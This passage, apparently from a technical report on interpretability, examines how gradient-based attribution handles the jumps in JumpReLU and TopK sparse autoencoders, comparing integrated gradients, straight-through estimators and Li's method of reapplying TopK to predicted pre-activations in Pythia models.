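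Their method finds every point where the straight path crosses a boundary. It then splits the function into a continuous part and a part made of steps, applies integrated gradients to the first, and adds the size of each step in the second. For JumpReLU, the two parts are a shifted ReLU and a step. In the ten-point example, the continuous part gives 0.5 and the step gives 1, which add up to the true total of 1.5.

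When several inputs change at once, the method must also decide which gets the credit for a step. If the boundary depends on only one input, that input gets all the credit, as *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) also explains. If the path crosses several such boundaries at the same point, the method divides the credit using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could change. Merrill and colleagues prove that this is the only division that satisfies their axioms, but the proof covers only boundaries perpendicular to the input axes.

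The boundaries in an SAE usually do not have this form. A JumpReLU boundary is perpendicular to the axis of the feature's own pre-activation, but an edge score attributes the change to earlier features. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of many earlier features, so the boundary is oblique to their axes. If only one earlier feature moves, as in the definition of an edge by Marks and colleagues, it gets the whole jump. If all of them move from their clean to their patch values, the proof doesn't determine how to divide the jump among them. Merrill and colleagues note that different sequences of continuous functions can approximate the same jump and lead to different divisions. They suggest assigning the credit along the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

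For JumpReLU, the natural version of this suggestion replaces the jump with a steep ramp in the pre-activation and applies integrated gradients to the ramp. Each earlier feature then gets a share of the jump in proportion to its share of the change in pre-activation. Let $\Delta_u$ be the part of that change due to feature $u$, and let the pre-activation rise from $a$ below the threshold to $b$ above it. The total credit for $u$ is

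$$\Delta_u\,\frac{b-\theta}{b-a} + \Delta_u\,\frac{\theta}{b-a} = \Delta_u\,\frac{b}{b-a}$$

The first term is the integrated gradient and the second is the share of the jump. The threshold cancels, leaving $\Delta_u$ times the ratio of the total change in activation to the total change in pre-activation. For the plural feature, this ratio is 4/3.2 = 1.25, which turns a change of 3.2 in pre-activation into the correct change of 4 in activation.

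If the pre-activation starts at zero, the ratio is 1 and the credit is $\Delta_u$. In the earlier example, two features each contribute 0.8 to a target with a threshold of 1. As both rise together from zero, integrated gradients give each feature 0.3, and dividing the jump between them adds 0.5 each. Each feature's total of 0.8 matches its edge in an attribution graph and, like that edge, does not give the effect of removing one source.

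Sundararajan and colleagues call such ratios discrete gradients, and note that some older attribution methods multiply them through the layers of a network. They object that the chain rule does not generally hold for discrete gradients, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. The corrected credit is exact for one SAE layer, but the product of such credits through several layers is therefore not guaranteed to be exact.

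TopK is harder because a boundary where two features swap places depends on both of their pre-activations, so it is oblique even in pre-activation space. In the example with $k = 1$, feature A fell from 2.0 to 1.8 while feature B stayed at 1.9, so a path for this change crosses the boundary halfway along, when A reaches 1.9. Integrated gradients give a change of −0.1 for A, from the first half, and zero for B. If A and B both raise the metric by 1 per unit, the jumps at the swap cancel and the estimate of −0.1 is exact. If B instead lowers the metric by 1 per unit, the true effect is −3.9 but the estimate is still −0.1. The missing −3.8 is the jump in the metric at the swap, and adding it requires finding the swap and knowing the effect of each feature involved.

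No published work appears to apply Generalized Integrated Gradients to SAEs. Li handles TopK more directly, by adding the predicted change to every pre-activation and then reapplying the selection.

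## Can a straight-through estimator supply the missing gradient?

A straight-through estimator (STE) replaces the derivative of a jump with an invented one. It works well for training the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE, because training needs only a threshold's average effect over many tokens. In attribution, which concerns one input at a time, an STE can recover a jump that lies well inside the path between two values, but it also gives credit for jumps that never happen.

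### The original estimator

A unit that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the switch, so nothing upstream of it can learn. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe a remedy from a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass uses the hard threshold, but the backward pass copies the gradient at the unit's output to its input, as if the threshold were the identity function. They call this the straight-through estimator and say it is "clearly a biased estimator". They say the estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but not necessarily for several layers.

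The straight-through estimator (STE) can train a network well even though its gradient is biased. One test used handwritten digits and a network in which 2,000 gating units chose which of 2,000 other units to use. Each gating unit was on about a tenth of the time. Gates trained with the STE gave a test error of 1.39 percent, the lowest of the seven methods compared, while ordinary ReLU gates gave 1.60 percent.

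### Training a threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a narrower problem. Their loss for one token is

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

and a threshold $\theta_i$ affects it only by deciding whether feature $i$ is on. On a single token, raising the threshold slightly changes nothing unless the feature's pre-activation lies between the old threshold and the new one. The loss is therefore constant in $\theta_i$ except for occasional jumps, and its gradient is zero.

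The average loss over all tokens changes smoothly, because a few tokens lie between any two nearby thresholds. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i=\theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, v_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the feature's pre-activations at the threshold, that is, the fraction of tokens per unit of pre-activation. Raising the threshold a little switches the feature off on the tokens just above it. Each of these tokens saves $\lambda$ in penalty, and its squared reconstruction error rises by $I_i$. (The formula for $I_i$ counts the feature as half on when its pre-activation equals the threshold.)

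Suppose that 10 tokens in 100,000 have pre-activations within 0.01 above the threshold, so the density there is 0.01. If turning the feature off raises the squared error on those tokens by an average of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the gradient is (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.01 = 0.003, so training lowers the threshold. The threshold settles where the feature, when barely active, reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average.

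To estimate this gradient from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and call the width of the window the bandwidth, written $w$ here. In the backward pass, the code uses the pseudo-derivative

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{\theta_i}{w}\,K\!\left(\frac{z_i-\theta_i}{w}\right)$$

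where $K(u)$ is 1 for $u$ between −1/2 and 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. The true generalised derivative is a spike of area $\theta_i$. The pseudo-derivative is a block of the same area, with width $w$ and height $\theta_i/w$. A similar block of height $1/w$ replaces the derivative of the feature count.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient computed this way for a batch of $n$ tokens is exactly the kernel density estimate

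$$\frac{1}{nw}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(I_i(x_t)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z_i(x_t)-\theta_i}{w}\right)$$

Their STE therefore estimates the gradient of the average loss. A wide window biases the estimate by including tokens far from the threshold, and a narrow one makes it noisy because few tokens fall inside.

They rescaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1, then used a narrow window, with a bandwidth of 0.001, and batches of 4,096 tokens. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said that hardly any pre-activations fall in the window with these settings, even for the most frequent features. He thought training works anyway because each step moves the threshold only slightly and the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches did not noticeably help, and other window shapes, such as triangular or Gaussian, gave similar results.

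If one token in 10,000 falls in a feature's window (a made-up rate), a batch of 4,096 tokens contains about 0.4 tokens in the window on average. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, which would include 800,000 such tokens.

### Variants of the training rule

Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the pseudo-derivative only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder learn from the reconstruction error through the active features. According to the same online discussion, the team also tried pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters, but this worked less well.

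Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic's interpretability team, report in *Circuits Updates* that they instead let the gradient flow through the STE to all model parameters, not just the thresholds. They use a bandwidth of 2 and batches of 32,768, after scaling the data so that the average vector length is the square root of the number of entries. For vectors with 2,500 entries, that length is 50, so a bandwidth of 2 would correspond to about 0.04 on the scale of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, or 40 times their bandwidth. The comparison is rough because the scale of the encoder also matters.

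Conerly and colleagues' formula does not quite match their description. It gives the pre-activation its ordinary derivative, 1 above the threshold and 0 below, and gives only the threshold a pseudo-derivative. The formula and description may still be consistent, because the sparsity penalty is also different. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features, which gives the encoder no gradient, whereas Conerly and colleagues penalise a smooth function of each activation's size, which gives the encoder a gradient through every active feature. If that is what they mean, their rule gives the pre-activation no pseudo-derivative either.

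More recent SAEs use the STE in much the same way. He and colleagues adopted the procedure of Rajamanoharan and colleagues for their Qwen3 SAEs, with the same bandwidth of 0.001 and batches of 20,480 tokens. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses an STE for JumpReLU and for a two-sided version that also keeps strongly negative pre-activations. Its TopK SAEs don't need one because they have no learned threshold, and they train on reconstruction error alone. BatchTopK SAEs don't need an STE either, since their threshold comes from averaging after training.

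### Smoothing the derivative for a single input

Attribution needs the derivative with respect to the pre-activation $z$, not the threshold. Applying the same idea to the generalised derivative of JumpReLU replaces its spike with a block:

$$f'(z) \approx H(z-\theta) + \frac{\theta}{w}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{w}\right)$$

The sign of the block is positive because raising $z$ has the same effect on whether the feature is on as lowering $\theta$.

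In the earlier example of 100,000 tokens, this derivative is right on average but wrong on each token. Raising every pre-activation by 0.01 switched the feature on for ten tokens, and the ordinary gradient predicted only 10 of the total gain of about 20. Suppose ten tokens that were already active also lie within 0.01 above the threshold of 1, and let $w$ be 0.02. The window then contains 20 tokens, and the block has a height of 50. Each of the 20 tokens receives an extra 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which adds the missing 10.

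The total is now right, but all 20 individual estimates are wrong. The ten tokens that switch on gain about 1 each, but their estimates are 0.5. The ten that were already on gain 0.01 each, but their estimates are 0.51. Training uses only the total, whereas an attribution score for one prompt depends on one of the individual estimates.

We can also average the smoothed derivative over points along a path instead of over tokens. As a pre-activation moves from its clean value to its patch value, it passes through the window. The table shows exact integrals of the smoothed derivative for a threshold of 1.

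| Change in pre-activation | True change in activation | Ordinary derivative | Smoothed, $w=0.5$ | Smoothed, $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With $w = 0.5$, the window runs from 0.75 to 1.25 and the block has a height of 2. The path from 0.5 to 1.5 crosses the whole window, so the block contributes its full area of 1 and the smooth part contributes 0.5, which gives the correct total of 1.5. The path that ends at 0.9 crosses only the first 0.15 of the window, so the block contributes 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, although the feature never switches on. The last row has a similar error for a feature that is on throughout.

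The smoothed derivative is effectively that of a different activation function, with a steep ramp in place of the jump. The estimates are exact for that function, and also for JumpReLU if both ends of the path lie outside the window. An endpoint inside the window causes an error of up to half the threshold. Narrowing the window makes such endpoints rarer but does not lower this limit.

### Narrow windows and few points

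A very narrow window would make nearly every exact integral correct, but software averages the derivative over only a few points. Suppose ten points are spaced 0.1 apart on a path of length 1. If the threshold can lie anywhere relative to the points, a window of width 0.001 contains one of them about 1 percent of the time. The block is 1,000 high, so a single point inside the window adds 1,000 / 10 = 100 to the estimate, although the jump is only 1.

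The average over many thresholds is correct, since 1 percent of 100 is 1, but the individual estimates are useless. The ten-point path from 0.5 to 1.5 includes the value 1.0, so it gives 100.5 for a threshold of 1, but it gives only 0.5 for a threshold of 1.03. The true change is 1.5 in both cases.

The noise disappears when the window is as wide as the spacing between the points. With $w = 0.1$, exactly one of the ten points falls in the window, apart from ties at its edges. The block is 10 high, so the point contributes 10 / 10 = 1, the size of the jump.

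One bandwidth cannot suit every feature, however, because each feature's pre-activation moves a different distance and so has a different spacing. Choosing a bandwidth for each feature requires its pre-activations at both ends of the path. With those values, one can check whether the feature crosses its threshold and add the jump directly by the method in the previous section, which makes the smoothed derivative unnecessary.

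### A single gradient

Attribution patching takes the gradient at only one point, so it doesn't average the smoothed derivative along a path. With $w = 0.1$ and a threshold of 1, a feature with a pre-activation of 0.99 is off but inside the window, and its smoothed derivative is 10. If its pre-activation rises to 1.5, the estimated change is 10 × 0.51 = 5.1, while the true change is 1.5. If it falls to 0.5, the estimated change is −4.9, while the true change is zero. A feature at 0.94 is just outside the window, so its estimated change is zero whatever its new pre-activation is.

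The original STE, which treats JumpReLU as the identity in the backward pass, does better here. It makes the slope $s_d$ in the edge formula of Marks and colleagues equal to 1 for every feature, on or off. The edge then multiplies the metric's gradient by the change in the later feature's pre-activation, which attribution graphs also use for their edges.

The next table uses the earlier feature $u$, which raises the pre-activation of the plural feature $d$ by 3.2. As before, $d$ has a threshold of 1, and the metric rises by 0.3 for each unit of $d$'s activation.

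| Pre-activation of $d$ | True effect of $u$ through $d$ | Ordinary gradient | Identity STE | Smoothed gradient at the start, $w=0.5$ | Smoothed gradient averaged over the path, $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| 2 to 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The identity STE restores the edge that the ordinary gradient misses, at 80 percent of its true weight, but it also creates a false edge when $u$ cannot switch $d$ on by itself. Scoring a circuit on pairs of prompts removes some of these false edges, because a feature that is off on both prompts has a node score of zero and does not enter the graph. The remaining false edges lead to features that switch on only when several sources act together. Giving each source some credit is arguably reasonable in that case, though it does not match the effect of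 patching that source alone.

Averaging the smoothed gradient over the path comes closest in the middle row. It falls slightly short of 1.2 because the path starts at 0.8, just inside the window.

### A hard forward pass with a smooth backward pass

The calculations so far assume that the metric responds linearly to the feature. When it doesn't, an STE has another problem. The backward pass computes gradients as if the jump were gradual, but the forward pass still jumps, so the later layers receive only the activation from before or after the jump, never the values in between.

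*AAC* (2026), a paper on estimating distances in graphs, gives a small example. A rule chooses between two reference points according to a weight $p$, and the quantity of interest rises by 1 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The STE gives a gradient of −3 when $p$ is below 1/2 and +3 when it is above, so the average gradient along the path is zero. The paper notes that no continuous function that matches the original at both ends could have this gradient.

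The same cancellation can happen with a JumpReLU feature. Suppose the metric is $|f - 0.25|$ and the activation $f$ jumps from 0 to 1. The metric rises by 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75. Its slope is −1 before the jump and +1 after it. A narrow block centred on the threshold gives both slopes equal weight, so the estimated effect of the jump is zero.

This metric is an extreme case because its slope reverses abruptly. Averaging the two slopes works well for a gently curved metric. For example, the earlier metric $0.3a - 0.0125a^2$ has slopes of 0.3 at $a = 0$ and 0.275 at $a = 1$. Their average, 0.2875, is exactly the change in the metric from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$.

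Smoothing the forward pass as well would remove the mismatch, but it would change the model under study. A feature just below its threshold would be partly on, and every later layer would receive a vector that the real SAE never produces.

### Relaxed versions of TopK

The same smoothing can be applied to TopK, which behaves like a JumpReLU whose threshold $r_i$ is set by the other features. Replacing the spikes in its generalised derivative with blocks gives

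$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i} \approx H(z_i-r_i) + \frac{r_i}{w}\,K\!\left(\frac{z_i-r_i}{w}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \approx -\frac{r_i}{w}\,K\!\left(\frac{z_i-r_i}{w}\right)$$

where $j$ is the feature whose pre-activation equals $r_i$. Unlike the ordinary gradient, this one lets competing features affect each other.

In the earlier example with $k = 1$, feature A's pre-activation falls from 2.0 to 1.8 while feature B's stays at 1.9, so B replaces A. With $w = 0.1$, averaging the smoothed derivative along the path gives the true changes, −2.0 for A and +1.9 for B. If A raises the metric by 1 per unit and B lowers it by 1 per unit, the estimated effect is −3.9, which is correct, whereas the ordinary gradient gives −0.2.

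A single gradient taken at the start does worse. With $w = 0.1$, A's margin of 0.1 puts it outside the window, so the result matches the ordinary gradient. With $w = 0.4$, the estimates are −1.15 for A and +1.0 for B. But if A falls only to 1.95, the gradient still predicts that B gains 0.25, even though the two features do not swap.

The paper by Sander and colleagues that describes TopK as a mask also develops a differentiable TopK operator. None of the feature-circuit and attribution-graph studies described so far uses a relaxed TopK to compute its scores.

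### Lessons from adversarial robustness

The name JumpReLU comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Attackers usually find them by following the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input. A function whose gradient understates its sensitivity can therefore make a network look safer than it is.

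Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They bypassed six of the seven completely and the other partially. For defences whose gradients were missing or wrong, they kept the real function in the forward pass and used a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. The STE is a special case of this method. Using the approximation in both passes worked much less well or not at all.

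A year later, *JumpReLU* (Erichson, Yao and Mahoney, 2019) proposed replacing the ReLUs of a trained image classifier with JumpReLUs to make it more robust. In one network that had also been trained on adversarial examples, accuracy under a standard gradient attack rose from 60 to 68 percent. Part of the benefit may be genuine, since a threshold removes small disturbances. When the attacker used gradients from the original ReLU network, which has no jumps, accuracy rose to 70 percent, but attacks built on one network are often weaker against another.

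Erichson and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on a network with a low threshold fooled networks with higher thresholds, but examples built on a network with a high threshold did not fool networks with lower ones. This suggests that the jump also hides information from the gradient. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients do not guarantee safety.

TopK has a similar history as a defence. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, used it in place of ReLU to make input gradients useless. They explain that such a network resists attack because its jumps are so dense in the space of inputs that a tiny change almost always crosses one, yet it trains normally because the jumps are sparse in the much larger space of weights, so training rarely encounters them. With the JumpReLU threshold, by contrast, the argument is that training does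 meet the jumps and averages over them. In both cases, we can infer little from successful training about the gradient on one input. The theorem in Xiao, Zhong and Zheng assumes that $k$ grows in proportion to the width of the layer, so it does not carry over directly to SAEs with a fixed $k$.

Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use, and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer. A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented this defence and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), their attack ran for more steps and used averaging to estimate the gradient better.

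The comparison shows mainly that a zero gradient through a JumpReLU or TopK is weak evidence of no effect, not that an STE gives accurate attribution scores. An attacker needs only a direction that eventually works, and can check each attempt with a forward pass. Athalye and colleagues say that their slightly inaccurate gradients are still useful when averaged over many steps. An attribution score, however, is a single estimate whose size matters, so an STE is better suited to suggesting candidates for real patches, the role Nanda gave attribution patching.

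Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence hides its gradients, such as random search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A feature circuit could be tested similarly by patching a random sample of feature pairs whose edge score is zero and counting how many have a real effect.

### The backward rule in attribution code

A custom backward rule attached to an activation function applies whenever a gradient passes through the function, whether for training or attribution. An attribution tool that reuses an SAE's training code therefore uses the same backward rule.

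The code in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' appendix is safe in this respect because it leaves the pre-activation's derivative unchanged. But such rules are easy to get wrong, and they thank Tom Conerly and Tom McGrath for finding errors in an earlier version of the appendix.

If an implementation extended the pseudo-derivative to the pre-activation, edge scores could change a lot. With a threshold of 1 and a bandwidth of 2, the block would run from 0 to 2 with a height of 0.5. An inactive feature at 0.8 would then have a slope of 0.5 instead of 0, and an active feature at 1.5 would have a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. The edge scores would depend on a bandwidth chosen to make training work.

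A simple test is to set a feature's pre-activation slightly below its threshold, then slightly above it, and read the derivative each time. Values other than 0 and 1 mean that a training rule is active. The test matters for edge scores like those of Marks and colleagues, but not for their node scores or for attribution graphs, because neither uses the activation rule's derivative.

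## How often do interventions switch features, and does selecting again predict it?

In the TopK SAEs that Li measured on two small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the active set at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. To account for these changes, one can add the estimated change to every pre-activation and apply the TopK rule again. On the pair of SAEs that Li studied most closely, this lowered the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error of predicting no change. The study did not include JumpReLU SAEs.

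### How often features switch

Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs. In each pair, one SAE reads the residual stream after some layer and the other reads it after the next. Three pairs are for Pythia-70M, one is for a version of that model trained on deduplicated text, and one is for Pythia-160M. Each of these SAEs has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active per token, or 32 for Pythia-160M. A sixth public pair uses ReLU. Li also trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, with 16,384 features of which 32 are active.

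The test used 512 tokens from held-out text, each from a different 2,048-token sequence. At each token, Li multiplied the activation of each active feature in the earlier SAE, one at a time, by 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Li kept the SAE's error fixed, so each intervention added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's own activation vector. Li then ran the model's next block (one layer's attention heads and MLP) and compared the later SAE's activations with the original ones. All other tokens kept their original vectors, so the results cover a feature's effect on the same token but not on later tokens through attention.

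On the main pair, which reads layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, setting a feature to zero changed the later active set in 84 percent of cases. Halving the feature did so in 65 percent, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 22 percent. By Li's counts, each intervention that changed the active set activated about two new features on average and displaced as many, because TopK keeps only 16 active.

Switching is almost as common with ReLU as with TopK, but it accounts for only 5 percent of the squared change in activation, against 73 to 84 percent with TopK. Under TopK, features that entered the active set made up 33 to 39 percent of the squared change, and the ordinary gradient assigns them zero. In the TopK pairs, a switching feature's activation typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its pre-activation. The ReLU SAEs also differ from the TopK ones in training software and training data, so the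 comparison is not controlled, but the difference is what one would expect from the two activation rules.

### Applying the rule a second time

To predict the later activations without running the block, Li first estimates how much each pre-activation in the later SAE will change. If an intervention multiplies the earlier feature's activation $f_u$ by a factor $\alpha$, the estimated change for a later feature $d$ is

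$$\hat{\Delta}_d = (\alpha - 1)\, f_u \,(w_d \cdot P v_u)$$

The symbols are the same as in the edge formula. Here $P$ is the Jacobian of the whole block, so it includes how the MLP and the attention pattern respond. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues instead replace the MLP and freeze the attention pattern.

There are two ways to turn these estimates into activations. One keeps the original active set and adds $\hat{\Delta}_d$ to each feature in it. This amounts to using the ordinary derivative of the activation rule, and Li calls it the standard graph. The other, which Li calls the margin graph, computes

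$$\hat{f} = \text{TopK}(z + \hat{\Delta})$$

where $z$ is the list of all the later SAE's original pre-activations. The table applies both to an invented SAE with four features and $k = 2$. It also includes a halfway version, which compares the new pre-activations with the old cutoff of 1.2.

| Feature | Pre-activation before | Pre-activation after | Activation, same active set | Activation, old cutoff | Activation, selecting again |
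|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pre-activations in the third column are right, the last column is the true result. B drops out and C replaces it, although C's own pre-activation has not changed.

The margins show how close B and C were to switching. B started with a margin of 0.1 and C with a margin of −0.1. B's pre-activation fell by 0.3, more than its margin.

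To score a prediction, Li uses the relative coefficient error, where "coefficient" means feature activation. It is the length of the vector of errors, over all the later SAE's features, divided by the length of the true change:

$$\frac{\|\widehat{\Delta f} - \Delta f\|}{\|\Delta f\|}$$

In the example, the activations change by −0.5, −1.2 and +1.1, a vector of length 1.70. Keeping the active set gives errors of 0.9 for B and 1.1 for C, so the relative error is 1.42 / 1.70 = 0.83. Using the old cutoff leaves only C's error, which reduces the relative error to 0.65. Selecting again reduces it to 0.

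### The precedent in attribution patching

The idea of using a linear estimate up to the input of a nonlinearity, then applying the nonlinearity exactly, comes from earlier work on attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied why attribution patching misses important components. One cause is saturated attention. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in its input barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch may move the attention to a different token.

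Their fix computes the patched attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all the attention inputs in a model takes less computation than two extra forward passes. On one factual-recall prompt pair in Pythia-12B, it removed most of the serious misses among attention components.

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues proposed the same order of steps for edges into MLP neurons. They estimate the change in the neuron's input linearly, apply the neuron's activation function, and multiply the resulting change by the gradient of the metric. Their main experiments concern node scores, so they provide little evidence about how well this works for edges.

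This proposal fits JumpReLU without modification, because a JumpReLU feature, like a neuron, depends only on its own pre-activation. The corrected edge score is

$$\text{edge}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_d}\,\big[\text{JumpReLU}(z_d + \hat{\Delta}_d) - f_d\big]$$

The plural feature $d$ has a threshold of 1, the earlier feature $u$ raises its pre-activation by 3.2, and the metric rises by 0.3 per unit of $d$'s activation. If the pre-activation starts at 0.8, it reaches 4 and the score is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If it starts at −3, it reaches only 0.2, so $d$ stays off and the score is 0. If it starts at 2, $d$ is already on and the score is 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96. All three scores match the true effects. The ordinary gradient gave 0 in the first case, and the identity STE gave 0.96 in all three.

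The prediction takes more work for TopK because it needs the change in every pre-activation, including those of inactive features. Li computes these changes with Jacobian-vector products, which carry a change forwards through the block, because backward passes would require one pass per later feature. Each product starts from one earlier feature's direction and gives the change in the whole later activation vector. Multiplying that by the encoder matrix gives the predicted change for all 32,768 later features. Only active earlier features need a product, so each token takes 16 products in the Pythia-70M SAEs.

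Forward derivatives would also reduce the computation needed to include inactive features in an attribution graph, because Ameisen and colleagues' method needs a backward pass for each one. They would save less computation in a full graph, where each earlier feature can affect many tokens and layers.

### When the prediction is exact

Selecting again gives the exact activations if the block is affine along the intervention, meaning that its output changes in proportion to the size of the change in its input. Writing $B$ for the block, $x$ for the original activation vector and $v$ for the vector that the intervention adds, the condition is

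$$B(x + tv) = B(x) + t\,Pv \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1$$

The later activation vector then changes by exactly $Pv$. The encoder is linear, so the predicted pre-activations are also exact, and applying TopK to them gives exact activations. The jumps in TopK cause no error because the method never differentiates TopK.

Keeping the active set fixed is inaccurate even under this condition. Li proves that the relative error is at least the square root of the fraction of the squared change that falls on features entering the active set. In the four-feature example, C accounts for 1.21 / 2.90 = 0.42 of the squared change, so the error must be at least 0.65. The actual error was 0.83 because B leaving the active set adds to it. For an intervention with the average share in the public TopK pairs, 33 to 39 percent, the lower bound is about 0.6.

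Real blocks are curved, so their Jacobian changes along the way. Suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$\|P(x+tv) - P(x)\| \le L\,t\,\|v\|$$

Integrating this discrepancy from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives an error of at most $L\|v\|^2/2$ in the later activation vector and at most $\|w_d\|L\|v\|^2/2$ in the pre-activation of feature $d$. Doubling the intervention therefore quadruples both bounds.

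The bound also guarantees that some predictions about switching are correct. A feature predicted to be on might have a lower true pre-activation than estimated, and a feature predicted to be off might have a higher one. The prediction for a feature must still be right if its predicted margin exceeds its own error bound plus the largest error bound among the features on the other side of the cutoff.

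Li tested a practical version of this check. Because $L$ is unknown, Li estimated it from the Jacobian at the start, middle and end of each intervention, which can miss sharper changes in between. The check also excluded interventions above a certain size. It accepted 668 million predictions that a feature would be on or off, and all of them were correct.

But most of those predictions were easy, because nearly all of the 16,384 or 32,768 features in an SAE lie well below the cutoff. On the main pair, with one feature set to zero, the check accepted 25 percent of all predictions but only 7 percent of the predictions that a feature would be on. The check is also of little use for saving computation, because estimating $L$ takes more computation than running the block.

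### How much the error falls

The table gives Li's median errors for interventions that set one feature to zero. The last row averages the eight pairs that Li trained.

| SAE pair | Ablations that change the active set | Median error, same active set | Median error, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 (main pair) | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
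| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M, deduplicated, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, ReLU | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Li's TopK SAEs, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 92% | 0.842 | 0.050 |

In the TopK pairs, keeping the active set fixed is only slightly better than predicting no change. Selecting again removes 84 to 96 percent of the fixed set's median error. It also helps with ReLU, where there was much less error to remove.

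The ordinary gradient seems to be either nearly right or badly wrong, depending on whether the active set changes, and the medians for smaller interventions don't show this split. When Li reduced features by a tenth on the main pair, keeping the active set gave a median error of 0.017. But only 22 percent of those interventions switched any feature, so the median describes the ones that didn't. On the pair at layers 1 and 2, just under half of all interventions at the three sizes switched a feature. The median error over all of them was 0.247, which lies between the tiny errors at the smallest size and the large ones at zero.

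The margin graph differs from the standard graph by tracking inactive features and recomputing the cutoff. To separate their effects, Li ran the halfway version from the example, which tracks every feature but compares it with the old cutoff. Over all three intervention sizes on the main pair, its median error was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for keeping the active set and 0.033 for selecting again. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from recomputing the cutoff. A JumpReLU threshold does not move, so comparing features with the old threshold is already correct.

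The prediction also identifies most of the features that enter. Across the public TopK pairs, 80 to 90 percent of the features predicted to enter did enter, and the predictions included 82 to 92 percent of all the features that entered. Neither the margin nor the predicted change is enough alone. Li tested simpler rules on the main pair, giving each the true number of entering features. Picking the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43 percent of the time, and picking those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3 percent of the time. Most features with large increases start too far below the cutoff to reach it.

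Li tried these better activations on one task, where they did not improve the prediction of the model's output. This result is related to the part of the activation vector that the SAE leaves out.

### Larger interventions and better estimates

Selecting again cannot correct a poor estimate of the pre-activations, and the estimate gets worse as interventions get larger. Li zeroed random groups of features on the main pair. The last column of the table shows the results of replacing the single Jacobian with an average over five points along the intervention, then selecting again.

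| Features zeroed together | Same active set | Selecting again | Integrated gradients, then selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.124 |

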